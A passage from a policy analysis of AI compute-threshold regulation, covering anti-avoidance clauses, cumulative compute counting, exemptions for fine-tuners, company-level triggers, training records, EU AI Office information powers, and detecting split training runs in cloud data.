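This helps with techniques that no drafter foresaw, but the authority first has to learn that the model exists, and people may have been using it for months by then. The authority also needs expert staff, and a small developer can't be sure in advance whether the law will cover it.

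In the United States, the statute itself should set out the agency's power and the criteria. Bullock and colleagues note that courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, as they did under the *Chevron* doctrine, so a vague power could fail if a developer challenges it in court.

The last clause deals with deliberate planning:

> If a main purpose of a step, or of its timing, was to avoid or delay a duty, the authority may treat that step and related ones as a single step, taken when the last of them was complete.

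An anti-avoidance rule based on purpose lets the authority treat several real steps as one, but not invent a step, a limit that American tax courts also observe. The rule leaves accidental gaps open, and purpose is often hard to prove. It also burdens honest developers, who have to be able to explain an ordinary change of schedule. A right to ask for a ruling in advance would reduce that burden. To find cases, the authority needs some information about training below the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites suggestions that regulators monitor compute there for signs of splitting or outsourcing.

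### The invented rule rewritten

With these clauses, the invented rule, which required a test before release and a licence before export, becomes:

> 1. A developer must notify the authority before starting training that it expects, or reasonably should expect, to produce a covered model.
> 2. It must test a covered model before releasing any version that an earlier test does not cover.
> 3. It needs a licence to export a covered model's weights.
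> 4. A covered model is one that meets any of the alternative triggers or that the authority has designated.
> 5. The clauses on counting, renewal, deemed events, affiliates and successors, transition, and avoidance apply throughout.

The table covers cases where the parent company is based in the country that passes the law and the law applies to the training its affiliates do abroad.

| Order | Original rule | Rewritten rule | Clause responsible |
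|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train with 1.2 × 10^26, then release | Test; licence for any export | The same, plus notice before training | Plans |
| 2. Train with 9 × 10^25, release, then add 3 × 10^25 | No test; licence for the final weights only | Notice before the extra training at the latest; test before the improved version goes out; licence for the final weights | Count; deemed events |
| 3. Train with 1.2 × 10^26, use only internally, distil a 2 × 10^25 model and release that | No test; licence for the large model only | Notice; test of the large model before wider use by staff; test of the small one before release; licence for both | Deemed events; count |
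| 4. A subsidiary trains abroad with 1.2 × 10^26; the parent brings the weights in and releases the model | No test and no licence | Notice before the subsidiary trains; test before release; licence for any later export, but not for the import | Affiliates |
| 5. Train with 1.2 × 10^26, publish the weights, then send them to a foreign partner | Test before publication; licence to send the weights, unless other law exempts published material | Test and licence before publication; the licence also covers the partner | Deemed events |

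The rewrite also covers the order that escaped both duties under the original, in which a developer exports a model below the threshold, has a foreign subsidiary finish the training, and then brings the weights back for release. A developer that plans this must now give notice at the start, get a licence before exporting the weights, and test the model before release. If the developer decides on the extra training only after the export, the export still needs no licence.

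The repair also creates a new gap. A developer can test a model at 1.01 × 10^26 operations, train it to 1.25 × 10^26 and release it without another test, because the increase is just under 25%. If the developer had finished training before testing, it would have had to test the stronger version. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the developer, before a model's first release, to test the version it will release. The 25% allowance would then apply only to later updates.

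### A university and its medieval charters

A university history department downloads a published model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It fine-tunes the model with 10^21 operations to transcribe medieval charters and wants to share the result with colleagues abroad.

Under the original rule, the department had no duties because it had used far fewer than 10^26 operations itself. Under the rewrite, the original model's operations count toward its own model's total, which comes to 3.00001 × 10^26. The department has to notify the authority before fine-tuning, test the model before anyone outside the project uses it, and get a licence to send it abroad, even though its foreign colleagues can download the original model, which is just as capable at everything except reading charters.

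An exemption for small modifiers repairs this:

> A person who starts from published weights owes no duties under sections 1 to 3 if it has added fewer than 10^24 operations in total and is not an affiliate of, or working for, anyone who trained the model earlier. This does not limit the power to designate.

Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, which would make the allowance worth about $1 million of computing. The historians used a thousandth of the allowance. An allowance of one-third, like the EU's for modifiers, would be far too generous here, because a third of 3 × 10^26 operations is 10^26, the whole threshold.

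The exemption needs its last sentence because modest fine-tuning can add dangerous skills. The UL2R method needed 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, which for this model would be 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 operations, so some effective fine-tuning would fall within the exemption.

The European Commission protected academics in another way. After consulting on its draft guidelines, it raised its threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23, because several of the smaller example models had come from academic groups and research non-profits. Raising a threshold is simpler than writing an exemption, but it also exempts commercial models of the same size.

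### Clear lines and purpose clauses

A developer can check its operation count against 10^26 before it acts, but it can't check its schedule against "a main purpose" in the same way, because the answer depends on how an official or judge later interprets its emails. According to Bullock and colleagues, uncertain scope leads some companies to do more than the law requires and others to break it unintentionally, while the public pays for more litigation and gets less protection. Clear lines matter most where penalties are heavy, because it is unfair to punish a company for crossing a line that nobody could see. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's blueprint for federal law, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, developers have no reliable way to prepare for a decision.

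Supporters of purpose clauses answer that a precise figure also lets developers stop just below it. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and Bullock and colleagues warn that definitions built on such proxies easily drift from their original aim. Once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. A legislature can add a clause for each new manoeuvre, but it will always be behind. A company that avoids a costly test by moving a release date also puts honest competitors at a disadvantage.

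Much of this dispute is about punishment, so a statute can give each kind of clause a different consequence. A developer that crosses a numerical threshold without complying could be fined, while one caught by the anti-avoidance clause could be ordered to do the test immediately and fined only if it disobeys. The second developer would get notice before any penalty and would gain little from rearranging its schedule. Such an order would come too late where the harm can't be undone, as when weights have already gone abroad, so exports need clear rules more than releases do.

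Evidence could settle part of the argument. If many more training runs end just below 10^26 operations than just above it, developers may be planning around the threshold, which would favour a purpose clause. Smaller models are more common anyway, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as the same range before the law took effect. But if an authority used its anti-avoidance power mostly against developers following ordinary product schedules, the legislature would do better to keep the thresholds and repeal the power.

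### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, would avoid much of this drafting by regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

They begin their case against model thresholds with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. They also argue that many risks don't belong to any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies. Or it might own a powerful agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could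 be dangerous together. They argue that a failure in one part of a developer's business can spread to the rest, as it can in a bank.

For sequencing, the main advantage of their approach is that nobody has to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. A covered company would report at regular intervals on major new abilities in any model it trains, stores or deploys. Between those reports, it would also report any major decision likely to add substantial ability or risk. A company above the spending threshold would have to file the same reports under each of the first three orders in the table.

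But the sample trigger counts spending by calendar year, so a company could also avoid it through timing. It could spend $950 million in the second half of 2027 and another $950 million in the first half of 2028, with almost nothing before or after. That would be $1.9 billion in twelve months without passing $1 billion in either year. Counting spending over any twelve consecutive months would prevent this. Spending can also be hard to measure, since the same data centre may serve customers by day and train models at night.

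Ball and Ramakrishnan find a different objection more worrying: if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss those models. They reply that the leading companies would still need special oversight, but admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. A spending trigger also misses a small company that buys or downloads a powerful model.

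One hybrid approach would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law if it trained a single model with 10^26 operations or $100 million of computing. California's SB 53 goes partway in this direction, because its safety frameworks cover how a company is run as well as its models. A proposal published in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Such a body would still need to choose a trigger that defines a frontier developer.

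The hybrid looks like the better choice for now, because it covers companies' security and internal use without relying entirely on one spending threshold. The most useful evidence would be how much time passes between a dangerous ability first appearing at a company above that threshold and first appearing at one below it. A delay of several years would favour regulating only the large companies. If the delay were a few months, the law would also need thresholds for models, whoever owned them.

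### Decentralised training and the value of compute thresholds

Soon after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds would not last. His newest reason was decentralised training, in which a developer trains one model across several data centres. Some proposed laws would have required data centres to check the identity of any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. Because the threshold would be published, a customer would know how small to make each part of a run, and could avoid the check by dividing 10^26 operations among four data centres, each doing 2.5 × 10^25.

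Distance between the chips slows training because they have to exchange updates constantly, and Ball didn't know whether a run could be split among data centres with different owners. He wasn't worried about the leading American companies, which had ordinary reasons to want the technique, such as spreading their demand for electricity.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, replied that secret training on this scale is very unlikely. A company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie brazenly to the government, with a good chance of being caught.

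The two articles are partly about different rules. If a law counts compute separately at each data centre, a customer can split its run without lying, so Transformer's reply doesn't help. If the law makes the developer add up its compute wherever the training takes place, splitting the run doesn't change the total, and only a false report would hide it. Ball's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on data centres' counts alone, but a much weaker reason to abandon the developer's own count.

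His older objection is harder to answer. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, but raising it exempts models that have become more capable for the same compute. By his account, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4, which had 1.8 trillion, on key benchmarks within 18 months. OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's size.

New ways of building models add to the difficulty. Caputo (2025) argues that rules based on compute assume that progress comes from ever larger pre-training runs, and that this period may be ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the case of a covered model that discovers a better design. The developer then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Even a complete training history wouldn't settle this case. The new model shares no weights with the old one and didn't learn from its outputs, so the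 sample counting clause would miss it.

Transformer's best argument for a compute threshold is that, without one, a law would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. It proposes using compute only to decide which models to test, and restricting only those whose results show a danger. It accepts that reasoning models like o1 weaken the link between training compute and ability, and suggests either counting reinforcement learning towards the threshold or adding a test for similar capability, though it calls the capability test "a bit of a fudge".

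Used this way, a compute threshold can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, as long as other triggers catch what it misses. The strongest evidence against it would be a series of dangerous abilities appearing first in models well below the threshold. An authority could check for this by recording the compute count of the first model to reach each serious capability level. If nearly all of those models were above 10^26 operations, the threshold would be working. If half were below, the legislature should rely mainly on capability tests and duties on companies. A large run that worked efficiently across data centres with different owners would support Ball's newer argument, but mainly against rules that count compute one data centre at a time.

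## Records that show what was done and when

An authority can enforce a duty to test before release only if it can date the test and the release, and confirm that the developer released the version it tested. Developers already produce most of this information for engineering or accounting reasons. But unless the law requires them to keep it, they can overwrite it or delete it when a project ends.

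### What a developer should record

The first record is a dated compute estimate made before training, listing the operations planned for each stage and the assumptions behind them. The developer should add revisions as new entries, because overwriting the first figure would remove the evidence of when it first expected to pass a threshold. Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify the European Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, so the developer should also record the date of that commitment.

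Each saved version of the model needs an entry giving its date, the version it started from and the computation added in between. An authority can then trace a model back through its earlier versions and add up the total computation. If the weights came from another company, the record should start with that company's model. In Cursor's case, users had to work out the model's origin from stray references to Kimi.

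A developer can identify a version of a model by its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so two parties can confirm that they mean the same model without showing anyone the weights. The hash doesn't prove when the developer saved the version, and the developer can change its own timestamps. If the developer sends the hash to the authority or an independent timestamping service on the day it saves the version, that proves the version existed by then, though it may be older.

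Test reports should give the hash of the tested version. Otherwise a developer could attach January's report to a model it changed in March, perhaps by mistake. Reports should also state the tools used, the number of attempts and whether the model could refuse.

Authorities learn little about a developer's internal use of a model from other sources, so they rely more on the developer's logs for it. These logs should record when somebody let a model change production code, start training runs or reach outside systems. A log of weight transfers needs to include the hash of the weights, the recipient, the country and the time.

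Contracts between developers can show who decided on later training, and when. If a partner agreed before an export to finish the training, the contract connects the export to the later training. A contract can also state how much compute earlier developers used, so that a company in Cedar's position knows the total it has inherited.

### A missed notification

Suppose a provider in the EU develops one model in two stages, and the Commission later collects these records:

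| Date | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Compute estimate | 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training |
| 10 May 2027 | Cloud contract | 5,000 chips for 18 days in September, for further training of the same model |
| 1 June 2027 | Release log | First version released |
| 1 September 2027 | Version log | Further training starts |
| 10 September 2027 | Notification | Provider states that it decided on the further training on 1 September |

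By the provider's account, it notified the Commission nine days after its decision, within the two weeks allowed. The compute estimate doesn't contradict this, because the planned total was below 10^25. The contract alone doesn't contradict it either, because it doesn't record how much computation the model had already used.

Together, the records show that the notification was late. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of it, the contract provides about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That brings the expected total to 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP, which the provider could foresee on 10 May. The notification was due by 24 May but came more than three months after that.

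The provider might answer that it reserved the chips only in case it needed them. A right to cancel without charge would support that answer, while a large deposit would weaken it.

### What the European Commission can obtain

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its requests for such records. It can ask a provider for the documentation the AI Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). That wording covers contracts and version logs. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer, or answers incorrectly, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

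The documentation that the Act requires includes few dates. *Annex XI* (2024) lists the computational resources used in training and the "training time", which a provider could read as a duration. The Commission should therefore ask explicitly for the dates of each stage.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the office to request the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the same access that employees have. Examining the weights shows what a model can do now, but not when the provider trained it. Access to the infrastructure may help more if the machines still hold their logs.

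The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work. This protects the evaluation but leaves a gap in the provider's records, so the Commission should keep its own log of what it did to the model.

The same regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of any continuing breach. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. In the example, the breach ended with the notification in September 2027, so the estimate from March 2027 could still matter in September 2037, and a retention period of five years would be too short.

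These powers cover "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". Neither article lets the Commission demand the cloud company's copy of the contract, or the training records of an earlier developer that isn't a provider of that model. If nobody in the chain is clearly the provider, it is also unclear who must answer. A legislature could close this gap by extending these powers to anyone who supplied weights or computing for the model.

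### The first requests

The AI Office soon used its powers to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler is a lawyer for providers.

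One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. According to Mondaq, the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties. None of these accounts mentions dated compute estimates, so it isn't clear whether the Office has tried to reconstruct the order in which anyone trained a model.

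The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems. But requests about general-purpose models come under Article 91, which states that the provider "shall supply" the information.

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered about that summer's break-ins were insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents, partly because a company may not yet be the provider of a model it is still testing.

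### What the American states can obtain

California relies mainly on what developers publish and what their staff report. In September 2025, shortly before SB 53 became law, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the contents of the bill's transparency report in an analysis. The only date on the list is the model's release date, and the list doesn't include training compute, so a reader of the report can't tell when the model passed 10^26 operations.

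Besides the summaries on internal use, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. The analysis lists no general duty to keep training logs. The state's Attorney General could seek them in a lawsuit, but the developer may no longer have them.

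A member of staff may know that the official dates are wrong. California's AI law protects employees who tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who schedules training runs may know the dates best and still not qualify for the AI law's protection, though California's general labour law protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to the authorities. In Europe, the AI Office has opened its own whistleblower tool, Mätzler reports.

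California's legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Illinois has kept audits in SB 315, with the first due from 2028. An auditor who only reads a developer's policies won't discover a test carried out after release. Picking one released model and tracing it back through its test report, version log and first compute estimate would be more useful. The access clause in the enacted text determines whether an Illinois auditor can insist on seeing those records, so drafters should check it before copying the law.

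New York's registration tells the state whom to ask, but the disclosure statement contains no training history.

### Training divided between cloud jobs

When a developer rents its computers, the cloud company holds a second set of records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that authorities could use these to detect a developer that divides or disguises a training run to stay below a threshold. The name comes from the banking offence of structuring. Their argument depends on five assumptions:

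1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record the hardware, duration and network traffic of each job without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. They can verify who each customer is.
4. They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The method first sorts jobs by total operations, speed and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potentially training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the suggested limit for a single job is 10^24, so that the parts of a larger run still show up.

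The second step adds up each customer's suspect jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed exceeds a limit, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

Seferis and Fist claim that customers can't defeat the sorting by disguising a training run, because they can add activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training needs. They also claim that dividing a run into successive jobs won't help, because the method adds them together, and that parallel jobs will be visible unless they can train almost independently. The paper concedes that such independent training would defeat the method. Experiments with it had used only four servers of eight chips each, on models of up to a billion parameters, but the paper's references stop in August 2024, so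 a regulator should look at newer results.

Seferis and Fist base all of this on assumptions. They didn't run the method on a cloud provider's records, and they report no rate of missed runs or false alarms. They acknowledge that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. They also say that reporting between providers is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political. Because the method adds up each customer's jobs separately, whoever uses it also needs to know which customers belong to the same group.

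False alarms could be a bigger problem than the paper expects. It would set the speed limit so low that a frontier model would take three to four years to train. For 10^26 operations over three years, that is:

10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second

The 300 rented servers in Malaysia would come close to that. A company can easily need more just to answer its customers' requests, and the method would trigger an inspection of it. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because they expect few companies to be involved. Testing the method on past jobs whose purpose the provider already knows would show how many unnecessary inspections there would be.

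### Developers that own their computers

Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, own data centres. When they train there, no cloud company holds a second set of records, so an authority needs other ways to check what they report. Erben and colleagues discuss comparing estimates made by different methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

Electricity use allows one such comparison, because the meter readings come from a utility. If a chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and 10 gigawatt-hours. A developer that used that much electricity but reported half the computation would need to explain the difference. There may be an innocent explanation, such as running models for customers in the same building, so the meter readings give only an upper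 limit on the computation used for training.

*Annex XI* already requires providers to document a model's energy consumption, but if the consumption is unknown, they may estimate it from the computation used. Such an estimate will always agree with the reported computation, so it is useless as a check. An authority should ask for the meter readings.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Even without code or data, a cloud company's records can reveal a customer's plans. A large reservation of chips suggests when a new model will arrive. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing names with customer identifiers, but there are so few frontier developers that a competitor could often guess who the customer was. Cloud companies may sell AI models themselves, so reporting to a public authority would be safer than reporting to one another.

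Logging internal use also means monitoring staff. An authority needs to know when a model gained access to production code and who had the power to approve that access. It rarely needs the questions employees typed, so the law can leave those out of the records it requires.

The AI Act's procedure protects business secrets but doesn't let companies withhold them from the European Commission. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, outside experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols. The Commission can require a company to identify its secrets and justify each claim of confidentiality, and may treat the material as non-confidential if the company doesn't.

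A harder conflict arises when the evidence against one company comes from another. Suppose the Commission proposes to fine Cedar, relying on training records from Alder. Cedar is entitled to see that evidence, but it normally receives a version without Alder's secrets. Only outside lawyers and experts whom Cedar names to the Commission can see the full records, and they are not allowed to pass them on. A company that volunteers records agrees to this access. Alder may therefore choose not to volunteer its records, and if it isn't a provider, the Commission can't use Article 91 to require them.
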